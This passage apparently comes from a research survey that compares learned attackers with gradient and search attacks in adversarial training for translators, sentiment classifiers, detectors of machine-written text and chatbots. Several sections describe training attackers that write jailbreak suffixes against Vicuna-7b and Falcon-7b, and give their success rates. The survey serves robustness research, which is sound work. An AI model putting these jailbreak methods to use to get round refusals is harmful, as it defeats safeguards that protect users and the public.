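This method needs only the outcome of the attack, so it works with any judge of success and with models whose gradients are unavailable. But a single reward for a whole passage does not show which words mattered. Jang and colleagues note that the gradient estimate is correct on average but has high variance, which grows in proportion to the size of the sampled vector. In one of their tests, networks predicted the lower half of a handwritten digit from the upper half. The error was 73.1 with this method, 59.7 with straight-through Gumbel-softmax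 and 59.0 with ordinary Gumbel-softmax.

Rare successes make the noise worse. If an attacker succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, about 90% of batches of 100 attempts will contain no success. Paulus and colleagues had this problem with proximal policy optimisation, a widely used reinforcement learning method. It found a working attack for a single harmful request, but training on the full set of requests did not improve the success rate. They attribute this to the sparse rewards and to having 32,000 tokens to choose from at each position, whereas earlier work on prompts had used vocabularies of around 50 to 200. Self-play systems also rely on rewards, so they need an attacker that succeeds reasonably often from the start.

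### Searching first and imitating afterwards

An attacker can also learn from attacks that a search has found. In the example, the search tries all three words on the classifier and finds that "slow" raises the classifier's loss most. Ordinary language-model training then makes the attacker more likely to produce "slow". The imitation loss starts at −log 0.3 = 1.20 and falls to 0.11 if the probability of "slow" reaches 0.9.

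Paulus and colleagues train their attacker on suffixes found by a search. At each position in the suffix, the attacker proposes 48 candidate tokens for each of four partly written suffixes. The search computes the attack objective for every candidate and selects four suffixes to continue, favouring the best ones. The finished suffixes go into a store of promising attacks, and the attacker trains on samples from it. The search uses the target model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

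Imitation is more stable than sending a gradient through generated text, because the attacker learns to predict each token from the preceding tokens of a stored attack rather than from its own changing output. The search also improves during training as the attacker proposes better candidates. Early in training, Paulus and colleagues' search found worse suffixes than AutoDAN, a gradient-guided search for readable attacks, but later its suffixes were as good or better. However, the search tests only words that the attacker proposes, so it can miss attacks to which the attacker assigns low probability.

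### What a shared attacker gives up

In an example from *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022), a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 related problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. A shared attacker can save time in the same way, but it can also be less accurate, because its average loss may fall well below its upper limit, the average of each example's own maximum.

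Suppose there are two reviews and two allowed perturbations, and each perturbation fools the classifier on only one review. The loss is 1 if the classifier is wrong and 0 if it is right:

| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Review 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Review 2 | 0 | 1 |

An attacker that chooses separately for each review picks A for the first and B for the second, and its average loss is 1. An attacker that cannot tell the reviews apart has to treat them the same way, and its average loss is 0.5. Choosing at random does not help, because if it picks A with probability r, the expected losses are r and 1−r, which still average 0.5. An attacker that identifies the review correctly 80% of the time gets an average loss of 0.8.

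*What is a Good Metric to Study Generalization of Minimax Learners?* (2022) explains why separate choices reach the limit. In adversarial training each example has its own set of allowed changes, so maximising the average loss is the same as averaging the maximum losses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) swaps the maximum and the average in a similar way in a proof, then maximises separately for each data point. With a shared network the choices are no longer separate, because a change to φ that improves the attack on one review may weaken it on another.

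*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions on the loss and the allowed changes, some mapping from examples to attacks reaches the maximum loss on every example. The proof doesn't limit how complicated this mapping can be. Any shortfall in an attacker network therefore comes from its limited capacity, the information it receives or incomplete training.

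Cremer, Li and Duvenaud (2018), in *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders*, call this shortfall the amortisation gap. A variational autoencoder compresses images into short codes, and a shared network predicts a range of codes for each image. Cremer and colleagues compared these predictions with ranges optimised separately for each training image. The gap was 1.34 nats, a unit of log-probability, for handwritten digits, 4.22 for pictures of clothing and 37.47 for simplified colour photographs. A larger network reduced the gap to 1.11 for digits and 3.09 for clothing. The gap may be larger in adversarial training, because the model is trained against the attacker, whereas the networks in an autoencoder are trained towards the same objective.

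Amos distinguishes "fully amortised" networks, which receive only the problem as input, from "semi-amortised" ones, which can also use the objective while solving it. An attacker that takes the model's gradient as input is semi-amortised and responds as soon as the model changes, whereas a fully amortised attacker needs further training to adapt. According to Amos, full amortisation tends to work best when solutions are predictable and have at most thousands of dimensions. Text is a hard case because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10^135 suffixes of 30 tokens.

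The gap seems large for text attacks. Paulus and colleagues' attacker succeeded against the chatbot Vicuna-7b on 56.7% of its training requests with one attempt each. AutoDAN, run separately for each request, succeeded on 92.7%. Part of this difference may arise because Paulus and colleagues' method favors natural text more strongly. Its suffixes had an average perplexity of 12.0, compared with 83.1 for AutoDAN's. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a language model would be choosing between at each position. The learned attacker can make up for the gap by trying again, since new attempts take little computation. With ten attempts per request, it reached 93.3%.

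### Why a learned attacker might still help

Gradient attacks in real training often fail to find the worst case. Jiang and colleagues argue that a poor attack can push the model's update in the opposite direction from the one the true worst case would give.

*Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) shows how much a weak gradient attack can miss. Hamm and Mehra trained a digit classifier to resist one-step gradient attacks, and the strongest such attack they tried caused errors on 8.5% of test images. They then trained a small attacker network against the finished classifier, with the same limit on perturbation size, and it caused errors on 95.6%. But a longer gradient search might have found these failures too. Jiang and colleagues found that a 100-step gradient attack was slightly stronger than their learned attacker that used one gradient.

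A learned attacker has more room for improvement in searches over real words. Paulus and colleagues' search eventually matched AutoDAN without using the target's gradients, so a trained network's suggestions can replace gradients in at least some searches for readable text.

Another argument for an attacker network is that its shared parameters capture weaknesses common to many examples. Such weaknesses exist, but a network does not always exploit them better than a single fixed suffix does. With one attempt per request, a fixed suffix found by GCG made Vicuna-7b comply with 36.7% of requests not used to find it, and one found by AutoDAN succeeded on 63.2%. Paulus and colleagues' attacker, which writes a new suffix for each request, succeeded on 33.4%. On another chatbot, Falcon-7b, the learned attacker did better, with 78.8% against 58.5% for GCG and 60.8% for AutoDAN.

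An attacker that finds only common weaknesses could even help if it keeps the model from fitting itself to attacks peculiar to individual examples. *Amortized Inference Regularization* (2018) argues similarly that limiting the capacity of an autoencoder's shared network can prevent overfitting. This is only an analogy, since an autoencoder's networks cooperate. On images, sharing the attacker's parameters across examples was not enough by itself. When Jiang and colleagues trained a classifier against an attacker that saw only the image, the classifier was left almost defenceless against a multi-step gradient attack.

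The plausibility penalty gives a third possible advantage, because the model trains on text that someone might write. How much this helps depends on whether the penalty allows the right texts. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, informally define the set of allowed changes to an input as everything that counts as equivalent to it. They learn this set by training a generator on pairs of original and altered images. By their criteria, a good set contains something close to each real alteration and gives real alterations a high probability.

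A language-model penalty does not by itself ensure that an attack preserves the meaning of the original text. If the original is "the film was dull", the penalty allows "the film was delightful", which is fluent but reverses the meaning, and discourages "the fillm was dull", which keeps the meaning but looks unlikely to a language model. The penalty also excludes some very effective attacks. GCG, run separately for each request, succeeded 99.1% of the time against Vicuna-7b with text whose perplexity was above 92,000. A model trained only on plausible attacks is not trained against such gibberish, though this matters less if a filter blocks high-perplexity text before it reaches the model.

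### Cycling between attacker and model

A model can learn to resist the latest attack but lose its resistance to an earlier one. The attacker can then return to the earlier attack, and the two networks repeat this cycle without the model becoming robust.

Hamm and Mehra demonstrated this with one-step gradient attacks on handwritten digits. In each round they computed attacks against the current classifier, then retrained it on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. The table gives the error rates for one perturbation size:

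| Classifier | Errors on images attacked in round 1 | Errors on images attacked in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.3% | 21.5% |
| After round 1 | 1.1% | 81.6% |
| After round 2 | 90.4% | 1.0% |
| After round 80 | 8.7% | 5.3% |

The second round of training almost completely undid the first. The cycling faded over 80 rounds at this perturbation size, but not at twice the size. At the larger size, the final classifier misclassified only 3.1% of images under a new one-step attack but still misclassified 68.8% of the round-1 images, which would not have shown up in a test against only the latest attack.

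Learned attackers can cause the same problem, because the usual updates ignore how the attacker will respond. Hamm and Mehra add a term to the model's objective to account for this. If L(θ, φ) is the average loss on attacked examples, the model minimises

$$L(\theta,\phi)+\frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert\frac{\partial L}{\partial\phi}\right\rVert^2$$

where γ sets the weight of the new term. The term is large when a small change to the attacker would raise the loss sharply, so it steers the model towards parameters that leave the attacker little to gain from its next step.

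At the largest perturbation size, an attacker trained against the finished classifier caused errors on 89.7% of digits when the classifier had been trained with ordinary alternating updates, and on 36.4% when it had been trained with the extra term. The two methods performed about equally well at the two smallest sizes and on small colour photographs. A simpler precaution is to keep old attacks and train on them again. Paulus and colleagues use a store of old attacks to train the attacker, and a similar store for the model would let it keep training against earlier attacks.

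### Collapse onto one kind of attack

The attacker is trained to maximize the average loss, regardless of how that loss is spread across the examples. In the two-review example, an attacker that cannot tell the reviews apart can reach an average loss of at most 0.5, and it can do so by using perturbation A every time. The model is then never trained against perturbation B.

Xu and colleagues saw such a collapse in their first attacker. The classifier's accuracy on attacked reviews was 99.8% for positive ones but only 28.4% for negative ones. The attacker had learned to make negative reviews look positive, but not the reverse. The overall accuracy of 66.0% did not reveal this imbalance. They saw a similar imbalance with gradient attacks, so it is not limited to learned attackers.

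To fix this, they compute the attack loss separately for positive and negative reviews, then train the attacker only on whichever kind it is attacking less successfully. Accuracy became 72.3% on attacked positive reviews and 78.8% on attacked negative ones. This works because there are only two directions of attack to balance. A language model can fail in many more ways, and nobody has a complete list of them. Paulus and colleagues instead rely on random sampling and their store of past attacks to keep the suffixes varied.

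### Attacks that change the right answer

The attacker can most easily make a classifier label a negative review as positive by rewriting it as a positive review. Joint training rewards this, so the attacker can learn to do it systematically.

Xu and colleagues tried three remedies:

- They trained the attacker to make the classifier unsure instead of confidently wrong, for example with a target of 60% positive instead of 100%.
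- They used embeddings that place opposites such as "cheap" and "pricey" further apart than ordinary embeddings do.
- They let the attacker rewrite only the words that mattered most to a classifier and copied the rest from the original.

With the balanced loss alone, 12% of the attacked reviews clearly kept their original sentiment, 80% were unclear, and 8% clearly reversed it. With all three remedies, 68% clearly kept it, 30% were unclear, and 2% clearly reversed it, so nearly a third of the attacks still had a doubtful label.

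Attacks on chatbots have a similar problem. In an example from Paulus and colleagues, the attacker added a suffix about recognising bullying phrases to a request to teach people how to cyberbully others. The chatbot gave harmless advice on how to identify and prevent cyberbullying, but the automatic check counted the attack as successful because the answer contained no refusal. Training the chatbot to refuse such prompts would teach it to turn away people asking for legitimate help.

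## A direct comparison in machine translation

Machine translation provides the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant trained translation models against a learned attacker and against doubly adversarial inputs, the gradient attack that swaps words using a language model's suggestions. On a small dataset, the two methods gave almost the same translation quality on clean text, but the paper reports no robustness figures for that dataset. It reports robustness for a larger dataset but includes no results for the gradient method there.

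### The generator and its losses

In masked adversarial generation (MAG), the attacker is a masked language model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words from the words around them. It reads the source sentence and the correct translation together and can replace words in both. The translator then trains on both the original and altered pairs.

The German translation of "the film was dull" is "der Film war langweilig". If "dull" is blanked out, the generator still receives "langweilig" as input, so it can usually infer the missing word. It might restore "dull", or substitute "slow" if that would make the translation worse.

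The generator's parameters φ minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{mlm}}(x,y;\phi)-\gamma\,L_{\mathrm{mt}}(\hat x,\hat y;\phi)$$

while the translator's parameters θ minimise

$$L_{\mathrm{mt}}(x,y;\theta)+L_{\mathrm{mt}}(\hat x,\hat y;\theta)+L_{\mathrm{discr}}(\hat x,\hat y;\theta)$$

Here x̂ and ŷ are the altered source and translation, L_mt is the translation loss, and L_mlm is the negative log-probability that the generator gives to the original words. Apart from scale, the generator's loss has the same form as the attacker's earlier objective with λ = 1/γ, but its penalty measures how badly the generator predicts the original words rather than how implausible the altered text is.

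The weight γ controls how far the generator departs from the original. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant set it to 1. If it were 0, the generator would only try to predict the original words.

Both networks start from scratch and train together, and Gumbel-softmax carries the gradient from the translator back to the generator. At the temperature used, 1, Gumbel-softmax can produce a blend of several words' embeddings. The paper does not specify whether the translator received these blends or single words on the forward pass. If it received blends, some of its training inputs matched no real text.

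The last term, L_discr, trains the translator to judge which tokens are original and which the generator has replaced, a task taken from the language model ELECTRA. It is not used to find attacks, and doubly adversarial training has no such term, so a difference between the two methods could come from this extra task instead of from the attacker.

### Clean text on a small dataset

The first comparison used IWSLT14, a German–English dataset of about 200,000 sentence pairs. The scores are in BLEU, the measure of overlap with a reference translation. Its formula is:

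$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\times B\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here p₁ is the share of single words in the output that also appear in the reference, p₂ is the share of two-word runs that do, and so on. B falls below 1 if the output is shorter than the reference. If the four shares are 80%, 53%, 34% and 24% and B is 1, the score is about 43. A good synonym doesn't count as a match, so BLEU is more useful for comparing systems on one test set than for judging a single sentence.

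Ordinary training scored 33.5, training with random word substitutions 34.0, doubly adversarial training 34.9, and MAG 35.0. The 0.1 difference between the last two is too small to rank them, and this is the only test in the paper with a score for both.

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant also ran robustness tests and ablations on this dataset but left out the numbers for lack of space. They report that every method made the translator more robust, that most of MAG's benefit came from detecting replaced tokens, and that the adversarial part had little effect. They add that almost any regularisation helps on such a small dataset. MAG's tie with the gradient method is therefore weak evidence about the learned attacker, because the detection task may account for most of MAG's score.

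### Robustness on a larger dataset

The second set of experiments used WMT17, an English–German dataset with 4.5 million sentence pairs. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant altered the test sentences in four ways:

- A public language model, XLM-RoBERTa, replaced 10% of the words with its best suggestion other than the original.
- They added an unknown character at the start of the sentence.
- They added an unknown character at the end.
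- They randomly inserted, deleted and swapped characters.

Their main measure is consistency, a BLEU score that uses the translator's own output for the clean sentence as the reference. A score of 100 means the noise did not change the translation.

They also added two controls that they say earlier papers lacked. One is random word substitution. The other is ordinary training with batches twice as large, because adversarial training processes an altered copy of every sentence and so in effect doubles the batch. Two further versions of MAG each drop one part of the generator's loss. The table gives results for vocabularies of 32,000 and 40,000 tokens, in that order:

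| Training | BLEU on clean text | Consistency: words replaced | Consistency: character at start | Consistency: character at end | Consistency: character edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1 / 26.3 | 46.7 / 46.9 | 65.3 / 67.5 | 74.3 / 73.6 | 28.3 / 27.8 |
| Ordinary, double batch | 26.7 / 26.4 | 45.9 / 46.4 | 62.4 / 68.2 | 72.8 / 71.8 | 27.4 / 27.0 |
| Random substitution | 26.4 / 26.7 | 49.4 / 49.4 | 66.2 / 65.4 | 83.8 / 84.6 | 29.6 / 30.9 |
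| MAG | 26.8 / 26.7 | 52.1 / 52.3 | 70.0 / 71.4 | 79.7 / 79.6 | 31.4 / 31.5 |
| MAG without the adversarial term | 26.9 / 26.6 | 47.7 / 48.6 | 64.8 / 67.0 | 86.8 / 78.2 | 28.7 / 29.6 |
| MAG without the language-model term | 26.8 / 26.8 | 47.6 / 47.9 | 66.7 / 65.7 | 75.9 / 70.9 | 28.8 / 28.4 |

MAG has the highest consistency on three of the four tests at both vocabulary sizes. It is more robust than ordinary training and, on those three tests, than training with random substitutions. The table omits doubly adversarial training because Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant could not reproduce its published results. It therefore cannot show whether a learned attacker makes a model more robust than a gradient attack does.

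### Where MAG's gain comes from

With the smaller vocabulary, MAG raised consistency under word replacement by 5.4 points. Random substitution, which uses no attacker, raised it by 2.7 points. MAG's gain fell to 1.0 point without the adversarial term and to 0.9 without the language-model term, so each term alone did worse than random substitution.

This test favours MAG, because a language model chooses the replacement words in both the test and the training. But this similarity can't fully explain MAG's result, because without the adversarial term the generator still fills in words as a language model would, and the translator gained little from training on them.

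One possible reason is that this version changed fewer words. It was trained only to predict the original words and received the translation as input, so it probably restored many of them. If so, the adversarial term may have helped partly by making the generator change more words, not only choose more damaging ones. The paper does not report how many words each version changed.

The tests with character edits and with a character at the start look less like MAG's training, since MAG replaces tokens and cannot delete them. MAG still came first in both, though on character edits with the larger vocabulary it beat random substitution by only 0.6 points.

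The test with a character at the end gives the opposite result. With the smaller vocabulary, MAG scored 79.7 and the version without the adversarial term scored 86.8. With the larger vocabulary, that version fell to 78.2, slightly below MAG. A change of 8.6 points from vocabulary size alone suggests that this score is unstable, and the paper reports no repeated runs to show how much it varies. Random substitution, however, beat MAG at both vocabulary sizes. A second measure, the average fall in a character-based translation score, shows almost no difference between the three methods on this test.

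On clean text, the learned attacker made little difference. Doubling the batch size alone raised BLEU from 26.1 to 26.7 with the smaller vocabulary, and MAG reached 26.8. Doubling the batch size did not improve consistency in most tests, so it doesn't explain the gain in robustness.

A translator that makes the same mistake with and without noise still gets a perfect consistency score, a problem that tests against human reference translations avoid. On a 2020 test set with many naturally noisy sentences, MAG with the larger vocabulary scored 19.9 BLEU, against 19.4 for double-batch training and 19.0 for random substitution. On two sets of news articles, it beat random substitution by 0.7 and 0.3 points. These differences are small but all favor MAG. The paper does not test the two reduced versions of MAG on these sets, so it is unknown how much of the gain comes from the adversarial term.

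All of these are static tests. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant did not optimise a new attack against the finished translators.

### How well the gradient results replicate

Cheng and colleagues reported that doubly adversarial training raised BLEU on the WMT14 English–German test from 27.30 to 28.34 for a standard translator, and from 28.40 to 30.01 for a larger one. On a Chinese–English task, the average gain was 2.25 points. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant could not reproduce the WMT14 results after discussing important parts of their code with the author.

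The smaller gains on IWSLT14 have replicated better. In the comparison with MAG, doubly adversarial training added 1.4 points. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2022) reimplemented the method in *PAEG* and found a gain of 1.05 points on the same dataset, from 34.20 to 35.25, and an average gain of 1.5 points on Chinese–English.

Wan and colleagues also list scores for WMT14, but these are probably not a replication. Their scores for the larger translator, 28.40 and 30.01, match those of Cheng and colleagues to the second decimal place. But Wan and colleagues report altering 20% of the tokens on each side, while Cheng and colleagues altered 25% of the source and 50% of the target. Different settings are unlikely to produce the same two scores, so Wan and colleagues may have copied them from the original paper.

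Much of the original gain on clean text did not come from attacking the source sentence. Cheng and colleagues added the parts of their method one at a time on Chinese–English:

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.59 |
| With language models that share the translator's embeddings | 45.08 |
| With language models and source attacks | 45.23 |
| With language models and target changes | 46.26 |
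| With all three | 46.95 |

With language models, the source attack alone added 0.15 points to the score, while the target changes alone added 1.18. The translator seems to have benefited mainly from practice at continuing after a wrong word in its own output. MAG also alters both the source and the target, but no experiment separates the effects of its two changes.

Cheng and colleagues measured robustness by replacing 10% of the words in Chinese sentences with similar ones. Consistency was 62.00 after ordinary training, 63.12 after training with a one-step attack on the embeddings in the style of Miyato and colleagues, and 69.23 after doubly adversarial training. Doubly adversarial training's gain of 7.2 points over ordinary training is larger than MAG's 5.4, but the languages, baselines and replacement words all differ, so this does not show that the gradient method is better. The test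 also has the same bias as MAG's, because a language model helped choose the replacements. *AdvAug* (2020), a follow-up by the same team, reports further improvements on the same kind of noise.

The replacements an attack is allowed to make also matter. Wan and colleagues changed the gradient method to replace whole phrases. In "a cooked hot dog", a word-level attack might turn "hot" into "warm", which breaks the phrase, while theirs can turn "hot dog" into "sausage rolls". On Chinese–English, allowing phrase replacements raised BLEU from 41.96 to 43.24 without a learned attacker. Ordinary training scored 41.09. They also found their translator more robust than the doubly adversarial one to random and synonym replacements.

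### Random words as a baseline

Random substitution gave half of MAG's gain under word replacement, so it is a serious competitor to both methods. Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, compared several simple methods with a one-step gradient attack on embeddings. They trained large English–German translators, then replaced 10% of the source words with words drawn at random from the vocabulary. These are the BLEU scores against the original references, averaged over seven test sets:

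| Training | Clean text | 10% of words replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.88 | 17.80 |
| Gradient attack on embeddings | 27.34 | 18.08 |
| Replacement with any random word | 27.57 | 18.93 |
| Replacement with a random similar word | 27.37 | 23.13 |

On noisy test input, training with the gradient attack added 0.28 points, while training with random similar words added 5.33. Takase and Kiyono chose the similar words by sampling tokens in proportion to how closely their embeddings matched the original's, which requires neither a gradient from the translation loss nor a trained attacker. The test noise used arbitrary words, but training on arbitrary words helped much less, so the gain does not come only from training on the test noise.

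The gradient attack did better on IWSLT14. With the same number of training updates, it scored 36.09 on clean text, compared with 35.22 for ordinary training and 35.64 for the best simple method. The simple methods caught up when given twice as many updates, which took about as much total time as training with the gradient attack. This fits Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant's warning that any kind of regularisation looks better on small datasets.

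Takase and Kiyono tested a continuous attack, so their results do not rule out an advantage for attacks that use the gradient to choose real words. They do show that a study needs a good random baseline before it can attribute a gain to the gradient or to a learned attacker.

### Training on misspelled words

Michel and colleagues trained translation models on two kinds of gradient attack. The first could replace a word with any other word, while the second could only misspell a word by swapping its letters, as in "Puorquoi" for "Pourquoi". Each attack changed three words per sentence. The training loss was a weighted average of the losses on the clean and attacked sentences, with weight α on the attacked ones.

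They did measure robustness after training, but only against the misspelling attack. The table gives the percentage by which that attack reduced chrF, a score similar to BLEU that compares runs of characters instead of words. These are the results for α = 1, where the translator saw only attacked sentences:

| Training | Czech–English | German–English | French–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.11% | 24.94% | 23.60% |
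| On unrestricted word swaps | 25.99% | 26.24% | 25.67% |
| On misspellings | 16.46% | 17.19% | 15.72% |

Training on misspellings cut the damage by about a third, with little effect on clean text. Training on unrestricted swaps made the translator slightly more vulnerable to misspellings and reduced its clean Czech–English score from 44.21 to 41.38, probably because unrestricted swaps often change the meaning. Training on an equal mix of clean and attacked sentences removed most of the loss on clean text, but still left the translator more vulnerable than ordinary training did.

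It is unclear how much the gradient contributed to the improvement. These translators had a fixed list of 40,000 words and treated every misspelling as the same unknown word, so the gradient could help choose which words to garble, but not how to garble them. Michel and colleagues did not train a translator on random misspellings for comparison.

The protection also seems narrow. In *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022) used training on letter swaps as a baseline and tested it on other kinds of noise. When they deleted words from Chinese sentences, the average BLEU score was 26.70 after ordinary training and 26.77 after letter-swap training. When they swapped neighbouring words in English sentences, letter-swap training lowered the average from 17.22 to 16.24. On real noisy text translated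 from English to French, it raised the score by 0.57 points. Lai and colleagues classify the method as one that needs no access to the translator, so their version may have left out the gradient.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar view of the wider field. It counts generative attackers as a form of adversarial training and finds that such training strengthens robustness to the types of attack it uses.

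Lai and colleagues' own method is a search attack that may change a sentence's meaning, because it changes the required translation to match. It replaces phrases, translates the result into the other language and back, and keeps cases where the translator under test seems to cause the errors. Training on these cases raised the score on the real noisy text by 1.34 points. Replacing phrases at random with a language model's suggestions, without searching for errors, raised it by 0.62 points, almost half as much. Similarly, random substitution gave half of MAG's gain in the word-replacement test.

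### An attacker trained by rewards

Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an attacker with reinforcement learning. (This is a different team from the one that introduced GCG.) The attacker goes through the source sentence from left to right and either keeps each token or replaces it with one that has a similar embedding. A second network checks whether the altered sentence still matches the correct translation. The attacker receives a small reward for each step that passes this check, and a final reward that is larger the more the translator's BLEU score falls.

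The learned attacker was about as strong as a gradient search. On Chinese–English, it lowered a translator's score from 44.06 to 35.48, and the gradient search lowered it to 35.52. Human raters scored how well the altered sentences preserved the meaning, giving the learned attacker's 3.79 out of 5 and the gradient search's 3.88. Random noise lowered the translator's score to 34.44, but its sentences were rated 1.45 for meaning. On English–French, the learned attacker did more damage than the gradient search at a similar rating, and on English–German it did slightly less.

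The learned attacker found some subtle weaknesses. In a sentence about the French presidential election, it replaced one Chinese counting word for people with another and wrote two numbers as digits. The meaning stayed the same, but the translation now had voters electing "five presidents of France". The gradient search, at a higher rate of changes, changed the president to a foreign minister and the number of candidates from 16 to 6, so a different translation was correct.

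Different translators share some of these weaknesses. An attacker trained against an older type of network lowered the Chinese–English translator's score to 33.14, further than the attacker trained against that translator did. On English–German, however, the transferred attacker did only half as much damage as the one trained against the translator itself.

Zou and colleagues then tuned the Chinese–English translator on a mix of original and attacked sentences. Its score on attacked test sentences rose from 35.48 to 40.31, recovering more than half of the drop caused by the attack. Its score on clean sentences fell from 44.06 to 43.60.

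This measures robustness after training, but the test is easy because the same attacker produced the training and test sentences. After its own training, the attacker does not query the translator, so it made the same edits before and after the tuning. Zou and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the tuned translator, which might have found new weaknesses. They also did not tune a translator on the gradient search's sentences, although they had built that attack for the earlier comparison. On a separate set of clean talks, the tuned translator improved from 11.27 to 11.73, but without a control for the extra training, it is hard to say why.

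### Work since 2021

No independent replication of MAG seems to exist, and later work has mostly developed the two methods separately. *Doubly-Trained Adversarial Data Augmentation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) continues the gradient approach. It adds a second model that translates in the opposite direction, to help find attacks that preserve the meaning, and reports better robustness for three language pairs.

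*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026) continues the learned approach, using reinforcement learning to write sentences that are hard to translate. In one version, the reward comes from a model that judges translations without a reference. In another, it comes from a model that estimates difficulty from the source sentence alone. Neither version needs reference translations, which can become outdated when the source sentence is altered. The main aim is to produce difficult sentences rather than to train a more robust translator.

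Ordinary translation models have become more robust. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared older translation models with recent multilingual models and large language models. The newer models handled many kinds of noise, such as spelling errors and abbreviations, far better, even when their scores on clean text were similar. None of the open language models in the study used any technique designed to make them robust. A gain of a few points over the translation models of 2019 to 2021 may therefore shrink or disappear on a current model.

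## Experiments on text classifiers, parsers and question answering

Robustness is easier to measure in a text classifier than in a translator because each text has one right label, so a tester can count how many attacked texts still get it. In the two classifier studies that compare the methods, joint training with a learned attacker produced more robust models than training on gradient attacks. But one study prepared its gradient attacks in advance and the other applied them only to embeddings, so the attacker's learning may not explain the difference.

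### A changing attacker against fixed examples

Xu and colleagues trained sentiment classifiers on about 407,000 Yelp reviews of up to 50 tokens each. They trained an attacker against a frozen classifier and trained a second copy of that classifier on the attacks. The second copy took two training steps for every step the attacker took.

For comparison, Xu and colleagues trained two other classifiers on the original reviews plus attacked versions. One set of attacks came from HotFlip, which uses the classifier's gradient to choose word swaps. The other came from TextFooler, a search attack that replaces the most influential words with ones that have similar embeddings. They tuned every attack to roughly the same strength, leaving the original classifier with an accuracy of 70% to 80%.

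The table gives the percentage of reviews that each classifier labelled correctly. TYC is another gradient attack, which mostly produces gibberish.

| Test | Original classifier | Joint training | Trained on HotFlip examples | Trained on TextFooler examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered reviews | 96.8 | 97.2 | 96.6 | 96.9 |
| HotFlip | 75.3 | 97.1 | 61.2 | 80.1 |
| TextFooler | 73.6 | 76.5 | 66.4 | 74.5 |
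| TYC | 75.3 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 73.1 |
| Learned attacker | 74.0 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 86.3 |

Joint training did best on every test, but the comparison is uneven. The HotFlip and TextFooler classifiers trained on one fixed attack per review, while the jointly trained classifier trained against an attacker that kept changing. Ordinary gradient training also recomputes its attacks as the model changes, but the table includes no classifier trained that way. The advantage could therefore come from updating the attacks during training, whether or not the attacker is learned.

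The HotFlip examples were also poor. In a complaint that a company was "hard to deal with", HotFlip replaced "hard" with "ginko". On a scale where 100 means identical in meaning, its attacked reviews scored 38.1 for similarity to the originals, compared with 84.1 for TextFooler's. Xu and colleagues suspect that such examples added noise to the training, which would explain why the classifier trained on them became more vulnerable, even to HotFlip. But when Ebrahimi and colleagues trained a classifier on HotFlip's character changes, it became more robust.

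It is also unclear whether the test attacks were adaptive. Xu and colleagues write that they attacked each retrained classifier, which suggests that they computed new attacks for each one. The HotFlip classifier's result supports this reading, because a classifier would normally do better, not worse, on old examples of an attack it had trained on. However, they do not mention training a new attacker against each classifier for the last row, and reusing the old attacker would explain the higher scores there.

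HotFlip barely affected the jointly trained classifier, which kept 97.1% accuracy. This is the most striking result but probably the least informative, because TextFooler reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 76.5%, only 2.9 points above the original's. Joint training may have made the gradient a poor indicator of which words matter. HotFlip would then miss damaging word swaps, some of which TextFooler would still find. Xu and colleagues did not test this explanation, for instance by transferring HotFlip attacks from another classifier.

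Some of the learned attacker's training examples probably had the wrong label. Two annotators checked a small sample from the version used in the defence experiment and found that 64% clearly kept the original sentiment, 28% were unclear and 8% clearly reversed it. A larger test with crowdworkers used a different version, which copies most words from the original review. Xu and colleagues left out the copying for the defence experiment because the classifier became more robust without it. The crowdworkers judged 50 successful attacks per method at each of two strengths. They found TextFooler's reviews the most natural and the closest to the originals, but the learned attacker's reviews kept the original sentiment most often.

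### Detectors of machine-written text

A fairer comparison would include gradient attacks that change during training. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Iron Sharpens Iron*, provide one for classifiers that detect machine-written text. Their method, GREATER, trains the detector and its attacker together. The attacker edits machine-written text to make it pass as human, in three stages:

1. A small trained network scores how much each token matters to the detector. It learns partly from the gradients of a public stand-in model and partly from the detector's outputs.
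2. A one-step gradient attack shifts the stand-in's embeddings of the most important tokens, and the stand-in turns the shifted embeddings into candidate replacement words.
3. A greedy search makes the replacements one at a time until the detector is fooled, then undoes any that turn out to be unnecessary.

GREATER combines a learned attacker with gradients and search. Li and colleagues compared it with two kinds of gradient-based adversarial training on embeddings, virtual adversarial training (VAT), which is closely related to Miyato and colleagues' one-step method, and a token-aware version, TAVAT. They also tested *RADAR* (2023), which alternates between training a detector and a paraphrasing network, and CERT-ED, which uses a fixed set of altered texts and no learned attacker.

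The table gives average attack success rates in percent. The five published attacks include TextFooler and A2T, which uses gradients to choose which words to swap. The eleven other changes include paraphrases, typing errors and added emoji.

| Training | Five published attacks | GREATER's own attack | Eleven other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1 | 96.6 | 33.8 |
| VAT | 52.7 | 89.3 | 34.3 |
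| TAVAT | 70.1 | 85.0 | 35.1 |
| RADAR | 11.3 | 71.0 | 17.1 |
| CERT-ED | 8.6 | 62.2 | 14.7 |
| GREATER | 5.7 | 46.1 | 1.8 |

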